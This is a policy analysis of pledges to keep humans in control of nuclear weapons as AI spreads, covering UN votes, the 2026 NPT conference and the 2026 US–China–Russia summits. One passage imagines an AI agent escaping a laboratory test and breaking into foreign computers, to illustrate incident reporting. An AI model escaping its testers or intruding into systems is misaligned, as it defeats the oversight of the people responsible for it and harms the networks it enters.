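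In a national fail-safe review, a government examines its own safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken nuclear use. The European Leadership Network wants states to repeat these reviews as they introduce AI, checking whether someone could corrupt the data and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. Other governments might learn that a review took place and what questions it covered, but the findings would stay secret because they would list the country's weaknesses. Rivals would still benefit if a review corrected faults, since an accidental launch would endanger them too.

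If militaries shared their testing standards, outsiders would know what a system has to achieve before it may be used, but they would not see the test results and could not confirm that the tested system was the one in service. Horowitz adds that advice on making AI more reliable may also make an adversary's weapons more effective. He would prefer to share something like permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because they improve safety without adding military power. He admits that nobody yet knows what the equivalent for AI would be.

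A risk assessment framework is a government's own procedure for deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes one for the United States. Testers would measure how often a model confidently presents false information, simulate attacks on it, and observe operators using it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Observing operators would help show how often people catch a machine's errors, a question the pledges leave open. If the United States published the framework, rivals could see which dangers it looks for, but it would have to withhold much of the test data and results because realistic tests could involve highly sensitive military information.

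Under incident notification, governments would exchange information only after something had gone wrong. Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set up procedures to keep naval encounters from escalating. A government would report that its system had malfunctioned and that it did not intend an attack. It would withhold the cause if that exposed a weakness, and it would probably not report a fault that nobody else had noticed. The recipient would also have trouble telling a real software accident from an excuse. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, when an unexplained incident is also least likely to start a war.

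Minimum decision times are the only measure on this list that outsiders could partly check by looking at hardware. They cannot observe whether a president will keep a promise to wait 20 minutes before ordering a launch, but a state could also lower the readiness of its forces. The European Leadership Network recommends this step, known as de-alerting, to preserve time for decisions. If crews stored warheads away from their missiles, inspectors could confirm it and satellites might detect the warheads being moved. The software would remain hidden, but this would matter less because a false alarm could not lead to an immediate launch from those missiles.

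De-alerting has serious drawbacks, though. A state whose missiles are vulnerable might lose them before it could prepare them for launch, and such states also have the strongest reasons to automate. In a crisis, a government that began reattaching its warheads would appear to be preparing an attack. De-alerting is also hard to apply to submarines on patrol, which depend on staying hidden.

### How an unverified pledge could still matter

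A pledge can affect behaviour at home even if foreigners cannot check it. The American policy on human control is now in statute, which gives members of Congress grounds to question a programme and officials grounds to object to it. Secretly automating a launch would involve engineers, contractors and officers, any of whom might tell Congress or the press. This safeguard is weaker in Russia and China, the countries Washington most wants to check, because their legislatures and newspapers have less freedom to expose the government.

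Military training may be harder to change than software. Engineers can replace a program overnight, but officers who have practised confirming warnings and authenticating orders for years would need retraining, and many people would notice. It is hard to know how much a pledge adds to these habits. In 2016, General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew. "I like the man in the loop", he explained, particularly for nuclear missions. He said this six years before the American declaration, so the pledge did not shape his preference, though it could help a later commander resist pressure to remove the crew.

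Breaking a pledge damages a state's reputation only if others find out, so the risk of that damage offers little protection against a secret system. The damage should be greatest for an automated threat, which has to be public. But in the first British experiment, the automated threat did not significantly increase how threatening people found Russia or their support for military spending, compared with an ordinary nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz think opinion of Russia was already so low that it had little room to fall. However, the threats did not mention any Russian promise to keep humans in control, so the experiment did not test how people would react if Russia broke one.

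## Military AI summits, the United Nations and the 2026 NPT Review Conference

A nuclear war started by mistake would also harm countries without nuclear weapons, so many of them wanted a say in the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Between 2023 and 2026, the pledge came up in an American declaration on military AI, at a series of summits, in the UN General Assembly and at the NPT Review Conference. The nuclear-armed states were much more willing to make the pledge themselves than to have other countries impose it on them. When the General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems in December 2025, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

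### The clause Washington dropped

The United States presented a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in February 2023. One clause repeated the wording on human control that the United States, Britain and France had adopted in August 2022. The version that the United States opened for endorsement in November 2023 did not mention nuclear weapons.

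General Shanahan reports the deletion but does not explain it, so the reason has to be inferred. Most of the governments Washington hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons. Under the clause, they would have promised control over decisions they would never make, and the text treated nuclear use as a matter for "sovereign decisions". A government that opposes nuclear weapons would have found such a text hard to sign.

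Washington may also have decided that the clause belonged in talks among nuclear powers. Jake Sullivan proposed human control to the P5 in June 2023, and his account implies that the negotiations that led to the Lima affirmation began around the end of that year. The two explanations could both be true, but events at the next summit count somewhat against the first.

### The summits in Seoul and A Coruña

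South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit in September 2024. About 60 governments endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", which restored the missing clause almost word for word and called human control of nuclear decisions "especially crucial". Most of these governments had no nuclear weapons, so non-nuclear states could evidently accept the clause. The Blueprint added that the clause was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. This reservation, which the American draft lacked, may have made the clause acceptable to them.

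The Arms Control Association lists four nuclear-armed states among the Seoul Blueprint's supporters: the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. China had joined a vaguer call to action in The Hague but did not endorse the Blueprint.

The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its closing declaration. Britain and France did, but China and the United States did not, so the summit did not commit China to the Seoul wording. The American refusal was the bigger change, because the United States had helped write the nuclear clause in 2022 and had endorsed it in Seoul. It still held that policy but had stopped joining large multilateral declarations on military AI.

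### What the General Assembly demanded

Mexico began consulting other governments in July 2025 on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command. It submitted a draft in October with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, later co-sponsored it. All six original sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but their draft does not mention it. This removed one reason to vote no, since the United States, Britain and France objected to four other drafts that autumn for citing the treaty.

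The General Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In its four operative paragraphs, the Assembly:

- demands that humans keep "control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons;
- urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, and to declare that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use;
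- calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums, including meetings of treaty parties;
- places the subject on its agenda for 2026.

Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding. Mexico also stressed that it created no new body and cost nothing.

The resolution's first paragraph is broader than any of the pledges it builds on, because it asks for control over the command systems themselves, not only over decisions on nuclear use. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) includes the management of nuclear forces among the functions of those systems. On that reading, the resolution would cover the automatic dispersal of missile launchers, which the Western wording does not. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight" either, so a government could claim to comply by having an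 officer monitor a screen.

### The votes

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on the draft on 31 October, and the full Assembly voted a month later. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, taken from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*.

| Text voted on | First Committee | General Assembly |
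|---|---|---|
| Whole resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Preamble paragraph on AI's technical failings | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |

The two paragraphs received fewer votes in favour than the whole text, mainly because some delegations did not take part in the separate votes. The choice of paragraphs is more informative than this gap, because the United States, Britain, France and Russia requested the separate votes and no delegation requested one on the demand for human control.

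France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against the resolution as a whole. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Russia gave the fullest reasons, in a speech at the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). It argued that AI in nuclear command was inseparable from strategic stability as a whole and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss it. It also called the draft premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, which is a fair objection. But a few months later, Russia told the NPT conference that new risk reduction measures among the five nuclear-weapon states would achieve nothing at present. That makes its argument about who should discuss the issue harder to take at face value, because the two positions together leave almost nowhere to hold the discussion.

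Mennesson and Harjani write that Pakistan complained that the draft ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them. They describe China's reasoning as similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes.

### Holding the pledge and opposing the resolution

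The three Western governments explained their vote in a joint statement delivered by France, *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said the draft "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated their 2022 commitment to human control, including the words "informing and executing". The Trump administration had therefore reaffirmed the wider wording half a year before its report to the NPT conference.

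The complaint about benefits has some basis, because the preamble mentions opportunities for AI only in verifying and supporting disarmament, not in catching false alarms. Mexico resisted this line of argument on principle. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5*, quotes its warning against "a narrative of the benefits of artificial intelligence for military purposes", which in Mexico's view promotes more efficient militarisation.

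Still, the complaint is a weak reason to vote no. Australia also wanted more about AI's opportunities, and it voted yes. Switzerland voted yes too, though it thought the text could have explained how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It abstained on the paragraph about technical failings, which it said seemed to confuse general digital risks with those specific to AI. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, cited the balance of risks and opportunities and abstained. If an unbalanced preamble had been their only objection, the three governments could also have voted yes or abstained.

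More likely, they objected to other states setting the terms. A government can interpret or revise its own pledge about its forces as it likes, but voting for the resolution would have meant accepting that the Assembly may make demands about nuclear command and return to the subject every year. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. The joint explanation of vote supports this reading. In a passage on the ban treaty, the three governments deny that the treaty contributes "in any way" to customary international law, the rules that can come to bind states through general practice. Governments worried about such rules forming have a reason to record their opposition early.

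They would also have to do more to "operationalize" the principle than to affirm it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggests what this could involve: automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials on the AI tools they use, and independent audits. The resolution requires none of these, and it makes reporting voluntary and subject to national security. But a government that accepted the word "operationalizing" could be asked how it was putting the principle into practice.

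The United States also objected to UN involvement in AI of any kind. On the same day as the nuclear resolution, the Assembly adopted a broader one on military AI by 167 votes to five, the United Nations reported. Washington had supported a similar text in 2024, but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it now warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France neither opposed the broader resolution nor abstained on it, so they evidently objected only to a UN text on nuclear command, while Washington objected to both resolutions.

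A casual reader might conclude from their opposition to the resolution that the three governments wanted to let machines launch nuclear weapons, which is presumably why they restated the pledge. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition on disarmament to find common ground, only for the nuclear-weapon states to withhold their support anyway. Switzerland, however, credited Mexico's concessions with broadening support among other states.

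Mexico was still promoting the idea a year later. On 3 November 2026 its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, told reporters in Madrid that humans must always take part in a decision to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). That term would also include chemical and biological weapons, which the resolution does not cover. The broader resolution on military AI provided for three days of informal exchanges in 2026 and a summary to the Assembly that autumn.

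### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The resolution named treaty meetings as one place to develop common understandings, and the next large one was the NPT Review Conference, held in New York in April and May 2026. A proposal on AI was much harder to adopt there because the conference needed consensus. The Assembly had been able to adopt Mexico's text even though six nuclear-armed states voted against it.

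Governments had more freedom in their own papers. The United States, France and Russia all described human control in their national reports, and the European Union welcomed progress on it. The three governments had voted against the Assembly's resolution, but their reports come close to what it urged, which was to publish a policy affirming human control and tell a relevant forum about it.

The United States and France had already made the pledge in 2022, so the resolution does not deserve credit for their reports. Russia's commitment on nuclear weapons appears to have been new. Moscow may have wanted to respond to the Assembly, or to avoid being the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states without such a statement. These statements did not put the principle into practice.

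The conference ended without consensus on an outcome document. AI is unlikely to have been the cause, because all five nuclear-weapon states had by then endorsed human control in some form. Negotiators can also soften or delete a sentence about it far more easily than they can settle a dispute over disarmament or a war. Still, a consensus document that included human control would have committed the five states to the same wording and given every other party a text to hold them to.

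### Whether the pledge legitimises nuclear weapons

Some non-nuclear states worry that language about human control of nuclear weapons makes the weapons look acceptable. A promise about "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use implies that governments are entitled to make such decisions. It also presents AI, rather than the weapons themselves, as the danger, so a government that keeps people in charge can call itself responsible without giving up any warheads.

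Equatorial Guinea told the First Committee, while discussing a different draft, that there were no responsible nuclear weapons and that a bomb causes global devastation however it is launched. Zimbabwe (2025) applied this concern to AI in its explanation of vote, saying that it had supported Mexico's draft "not as a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons, and that reducing risks does not replace disarmament.

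Both countries nevertheless backed the resolution, and Equatorial Guinea co-sponsored it. They treated the risk of legitimizing nuclear weapons as a problem of wording, and the sponsors had drafted the text with that risk in mind. The phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" appears four times in two pages, and the preamble affirms that risk reduction is not a substitute for disarmament. The Western pledge itself has no such limit, although another part of the 2022 joint paper that contained it made the same point about disarmament.

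The main reply to the objection is that an accidental launch would kill people whether or not anyone regarded the weapons as legitimate. A country that expects disarmament to take decades still has good reason to want fewer accidents in the meantime. It also seems unlikely that any nuclear-armed state would disarm sooner if it had never made the pledge. The objection applies more strongly to how governments use the pledge. In 2022, the three Western states cited it as part of their evidence that they were meeting Article VI. A caveat in a UN resolution cannot prevent this, because a government can quote the pledge and omit the caveat.

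Lederer reported in December 2026 that the ban treaty's 75 parties, the states most opposed to nuclear weapons, had appealed for human control at the treaty's first review conference. At a forum before the conference, speakers had warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Because the treaty prohibits nuclear weapons altogether, nobody could reasonably read the parties' appeal as permission to keep them.

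## The US, Chinese and Russian summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, where Vladimir Putin joined them. The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and together with Russia they promised another on nuclear risks. The promise of nuclear talks does not mention AI, and the agenda that American officials have announced for the AI dialogue does not include nuclear weapons.

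### Beijing, May: two meanings of strategic stability

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Davenport describes this phrase as a new Chinese label for the whole relationship, covering politics and economics as well as the military balance. That is broader than the promise about first strikes and arms racing that the phrase suggests to nuclear specialists. The White House adopted the label two days later in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), adding that the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity".

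*China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' summaries and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. American officials generally use "strategic stability" to mean lowering the risk of war between rivals. The White House mainly used the summit to advertise trade deals. For Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the phrase also meant keeping competition within "proper limits", accepting each country's political system and respecting China's "core interests", the most important of which is Taiwan. Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

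The two definitions can lead to opposite judgements of the same action. If the United States sells air-defence missiles to Taiwan, the sale barely affects stability in the nuclear sense, because China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is unchanged, but it is a serious breach in Beijing's sense. If China builds more missile silos, American officials see an arms race, but Wang's definition does not forbid it. This difference was already evident in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear consultations with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

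Trump was more willing than his predecessor to bargain over those sales. After the summit, Davenport reports, he said he was holding back a package for Taiwan worth up to $14 billion and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted in return. The delay at least avoided adding to the grievance China cited in 2024.

The only news on nuclear weapons came from Trump. On the flight home, he told reporters that he had presented Xi with a "denuclearization" proposal and received "a very positive response", though he did not want to say that anyone had committed to anything. In January he had said he would seek arms control negotiations with both Xi and Putin. He denied that he now wanted to extend New START, which had expired in February, and add China to it, but gave few other details. Wang did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit.

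On AI, the two governments planned to discuss a different danger, that non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal groups could obtain the most advanced models. They could cooperate on this without limiting their own armed forces. In a joint statement, Senate Foreign Relations Democrats (2026) welcomed the planned talks but warned that AI safety must not become "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender", by which they meant selling advanced chips to Chinese companies with military ties.

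In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and analysts had the opposite suspicion, that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the technology race. Chinese officials had reacted similarly to American proposals in 2024. But some Chinese academics were more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) argued that the Beijing summit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. AI therefore already falls under strategic stability in the broad Chinese sense of the term, alongside trade and Taiwan, without any particular connection to nuclear weapons.

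### Washington, September: the AI dialogue and the incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to Beijing Review's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), the presidents now based their relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The White House's May version had not included "respect". The word matters to Beijing, which in 2024 had made further arms control consultations conditional on American respect for its core interests. The White House still used only "fair" and "reciprocal" in the title of its own summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

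The main result on AI was an agreement to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical apart from two details:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
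| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Researchers normally reserve the term for future systems far more capable than people, so the title makes the dialogue sound more specialised than it is. The White House said both presidents had agreed to use the term, but China kept "AI" in its text.

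*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Those discussions were part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). Both governments referred to a "next" exchange, probably because they counted these discussions as the first. By contrast, diplomats and National Security Council officials led the Geneva talks of May 2024. If AI stays in the trade consultations, a dispute over tariffs or chips could disrupt the dialogue more easily than one over warheads.

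Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but neither government has defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had proposed reporting AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Bessent later said that each government should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

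The US–Russian cyber channels of 2013 had no definition of an incident either, but a definition matters more when a government is warning about its own AI model. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and began breaking into foreign computers. Beijing would have to decide whether this was serious enough to report, knowing that a report would reveal a failure the Americans might not yet have noticed. An agreed reporting threshold would make it harder for Beijing to justify its silence later.

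The presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This work is separate from the AI channel. A warning about a fault in military software would more naturally go through the military lines, since the officers receiving it could act on it, but the governments have not said which channel they would use for such cases.

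Nuclear weapons came up in Washington only as an American proposal. The White House stated that Trump had "advocated" three-way arms control negotiations with Russia and China, which does not indicate how Xi responded. Moscow responded that Britain and France should also take part, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Трамп выступил за трехсторонние переговоры с РФ и КНР по вооружениям* (2026).

### Whether the AI dialogue met

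Bessent described the dialogue's agenda in a New York speech on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Bessent did not mention nuclear command, and his department has no part in running nuclear forces, though an official could raise the subject under "human judgment".

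The governments' announcements do not name anyone to lead the dialogue. Bessent is the most likely person to lead the American side, since he helped prepare the agreement and has done most of the talking about it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying that Washington had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue", which refers to setting up the dialogue rather than holding a session.

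It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline. On 17 November, EconoTimes still listed the talks as due. Three days later, its article *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026) mentioned the deadline but did not report that a session had taken place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and either government could count that conversation as the promised exchange. But a conversation between presidents would not accomplish what Bessent had described, because comparing test methods requires specialists.

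### Shenzhen: the three-way declaration

Xi hosted Trump and Putin on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It was the first meeting of its kind between leaders of the three countries. They issued a one-page declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its first three points deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and complaints about the International Criminal Court. In the fourth and last, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

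The declaration does not mention AI or human control. It repeats the sentence about nuclear war from the P5 leaders' statement of January 2022, but omits their more relevant promise to guard against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons.

The three countries did commit themselves to "maintaining strategic stability", in a sentence at the top of the text. Russia's definition of the phrase includes missile defences and conventional missiles, and differs from both the American and the Chinese definitions. All three could sign the sentence because it did not require them to choose one definition. Officials would have to deal with these differences as soon as they tried to agree on what a dialogue should cover.

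The promise is still a change for China, which had rejected three-way talks as recently as February. Xi's statement before the Shenzhen meeting left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. But Beijing may not have dropped the condition. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese were offering to stop their build-up if he reduced the American arsenal by 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. The declaration would also have been easier for China to sign because it promises a dialogue on risks and proliferation and avoids the terms "arms control" and "reductions". Trump, however, said in his opening remarks that the three countries should discuss cutting the number of weapons.

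Russia's stated position had also changed. Earlier in the year it had told the NPT Review Conference that new measures to reduce nuclear risk would achieve nothing at present. One attraction of a three-way dialogue for Russia is that it would exclude Britain and France, whose growing nuclear coordination Russia had complained about. Russian and Chinese officials also used the meeting to recall their countries' wartime alliance with the United States, and Xi called the three "the main victors of World War II". Russia could still insist on including Britain and France if the dialogue turned to limits on weapons, since it had asked for that as recently as September.

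The presidents set no steps, timetable or method of verification. Putin said afterwards that the discussion had been open and that he thought none of them had expected it. The Arms Control Association also reports that American and Chinese officials had met quietly earlier in the year, before Shenzhen, on the margins of larger gatherings to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. China rejects the allegations.

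### Rules for AI at the same summit

Trump and Xi took different positions on AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. In a speech there, Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good" apart from "some bad elements", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). Xi had called in July for shared international rules and technical standards. When he met Trump on 19 November, he urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

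Trump's position was consistent with his agreement to talk to China. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made the same distinction in September, when he wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration accepts a bilateral arrangement that it can shape and leave, but refuses rules written by many countries. It had taken a similar approach to nuclear command in 2025, when it restated the American pledge of human control but voted against the UN resolution that demanded such a pledge. This approach favours small forums for any further agreement on AI and nuclear weapons.

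### What Bessent announced on 20 November

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

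These are different commitments. Many warships have guns that can shoot down an incoming missile without waiting for an order. Such a gun would be a problem under the first version, because the machine makes a military decision alone, but the other two would allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. The second and third versions also fit better with American policy on conventional weapons, which calls for human judgment but does not require constant supervision. Bessent's remarks were unscripted, so his wording may not match anything the presidents said to each other.

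Even the narrower versions cover more than the affirmation Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, but so are a blockade and a missile attack on an airfield. The phrase might also cover the automatic dispersal of mobile nuclear missiles, which the Lima affirmation does not.

The understanding is weaker in another respect, because "involved" requires less of a person than "control" does. It could describe an officer who only watches a countdown. The word may suit the United States, which has avoided the phrase "human control" for conventional weapons. Unlike the American, British and French pledge of 2022, neither the understanding nor the Lima affirmation covers the information and advice that lead to a decision.

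| | Lima affirmation, November 2024 | Three-way declaration, 19 November 2026 | Understanding described by Bessent, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Written summaries from both governments | Joint text of three presidents | American official's television interview |
| Mentions nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mentions AI | Only in the surrounding paragraph | No | Yes |
| Decisions it covers | Use of nuclear weapons | None | "Major" military operations, or "any" decision by AI |
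| What it asks of humans | "Control" | Nothing | To be "involved" |

The difference in form matters as much as the wording. After Lima, both governments published the nuclear sentence in almost the same words, so each can hold the other to it. According to EconoTimes's summary of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of Shenzhen, Xi asked for human control of AI in general. His proposal is compatible with what Bessent described but does not mention military operations. A written sentence published by both governments would settle which of Bessent's three versions they mean.

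Bessent insisted that the understanding would hold however hard the two countries competed over AI. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks. He also said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chip sales. He was treating military safeguards as separate from the technology race. Beijing may find the two harder to separate, since the AI talks of 2024 lapsed amid a dispute over export controls.

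### The position in early December

The three-way nuclear dialogue had been promised but had not begun by the start of December. The Arms Control Association's account that month gives no date for a first session and names no officials who would attend. Trump and Xi may meet for a fourth time later in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

Neither of the new dialogues is an obvious place to discuss human control of nuclear weapons. The nuclear dialogue would include Russia and could cover the subject as a way of reducing risk, but the declaration does not call for this. In the AI dialogue, the United States and China could treat it as a question of human judgment, as Biden and Xi did in Lima, but Russia would be excluded and economic officials would handle the subject unless the two governments sent others.

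## Whether frontier general-purpose AI belongs on the strategic stability agenda

The pledges of human control mainly concern software inside nuclear command. Frontier general-purpose AI models are the most capable models, and they can be used for many tasks. Companies build them mostly for civilian customers, but they could affect the nuclear balance without any connection to a nuclear system. An intelligence agency might use one to break into a rival's network, or a government might fear what a rival's next model will be able to do. Whether stability talks should cover such models depends on how plausible these effects are and whether nuclear diplomats could do anything about them.

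### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that advanced AI might locate every mobile launcher and produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. According to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026), Chinese analysts fear that American surveillance using AI could expose China's launchers on land and at sea to precise long-range strikes, while AI also improves American missile defences. Qi Haotian, writing in Tsinghua CISS's June 2026 collection, adds that a weaker country in this position could face a "use it or lose it" dilemma.

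Research gives little support to the fear that AI will expose missile submarines. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies in this debate and found that AI would improve detection only in the processing of passive sonar, which listens for the noise a submarine makes. Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects measures that protect submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, partly because a navy can use the same tracking technology to guard its own fleet.

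Launchers on land are easier to watch than submarines because drones and satellites can see them. But an attacker would have to track all of them at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the attacker would also have to destroy the victim's submarines within minutes and prevent the victim from launching on warning.

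A calculation with invented figures shows how hard it is to destroy every launcher. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 50 is only 8%. It rises to 61% if the chance against each launcher is 99%, and to 95% if it is 99.9%. Since a single surviving missile could destroy a city, few leaders would accept even a 95% chance of success.

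At 95%, however, the defender could expect to keep only two or three launchers out of 50, and missile defences might stop the missiles those launchers fired. A government in that position has good reason to build more missiles or to send its launchers out of their bases early in a crisis. AI surveillance could therefore encourage an arms race long before it made a disarming strike feasible. But the same technologies may also help the defender. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) notes that they offer new ways to deceive an attacker and to keep communications working.

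General-purpose models matter to strategic stability mainly because they might speed up research on better sensors and weapons, which makes decades-long forecasts less reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. That estimate was far too long. Submarine detection should progress more slowly than mathematics because undersea sensors have physical limits. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that, according to Horowitz, navies would first need better batteries and smaller electronics.

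### Cyber attacks on command networks

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if a cyberattack blocks the order to fire them. General-purpose models bear more directly on this danger because writing and analysing software are among their main uses. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that Russian cyber operations against Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine raised fears for the security of nuclear command. None of those operations disabled a nuclear command network, and such networks have backups that ordinary government systems lack.

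The most detailed Chinese discussion comes from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang cites a report by the AI company Anthropic as evidence that traditional defences are "completely inadequate" against AI agents. That conclusion seems too sweeping because defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and the Pentagon is already adding AI to the cyber defences of its nuclear command system.

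A misunderstanding is more likely than a successful attack. Chinese strategists know that the United States has pursued "left-of-launch" methods, which would use cyber or electronic means to disable missiles before launch. If they found an American intruder in a military network, they might assume it was preparing to disable missiles, even if it was only collecting intelligence on conventional forces. Trust is already low. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's national time service since 2022, and Washington has made similar accusations about Chinese hackers.

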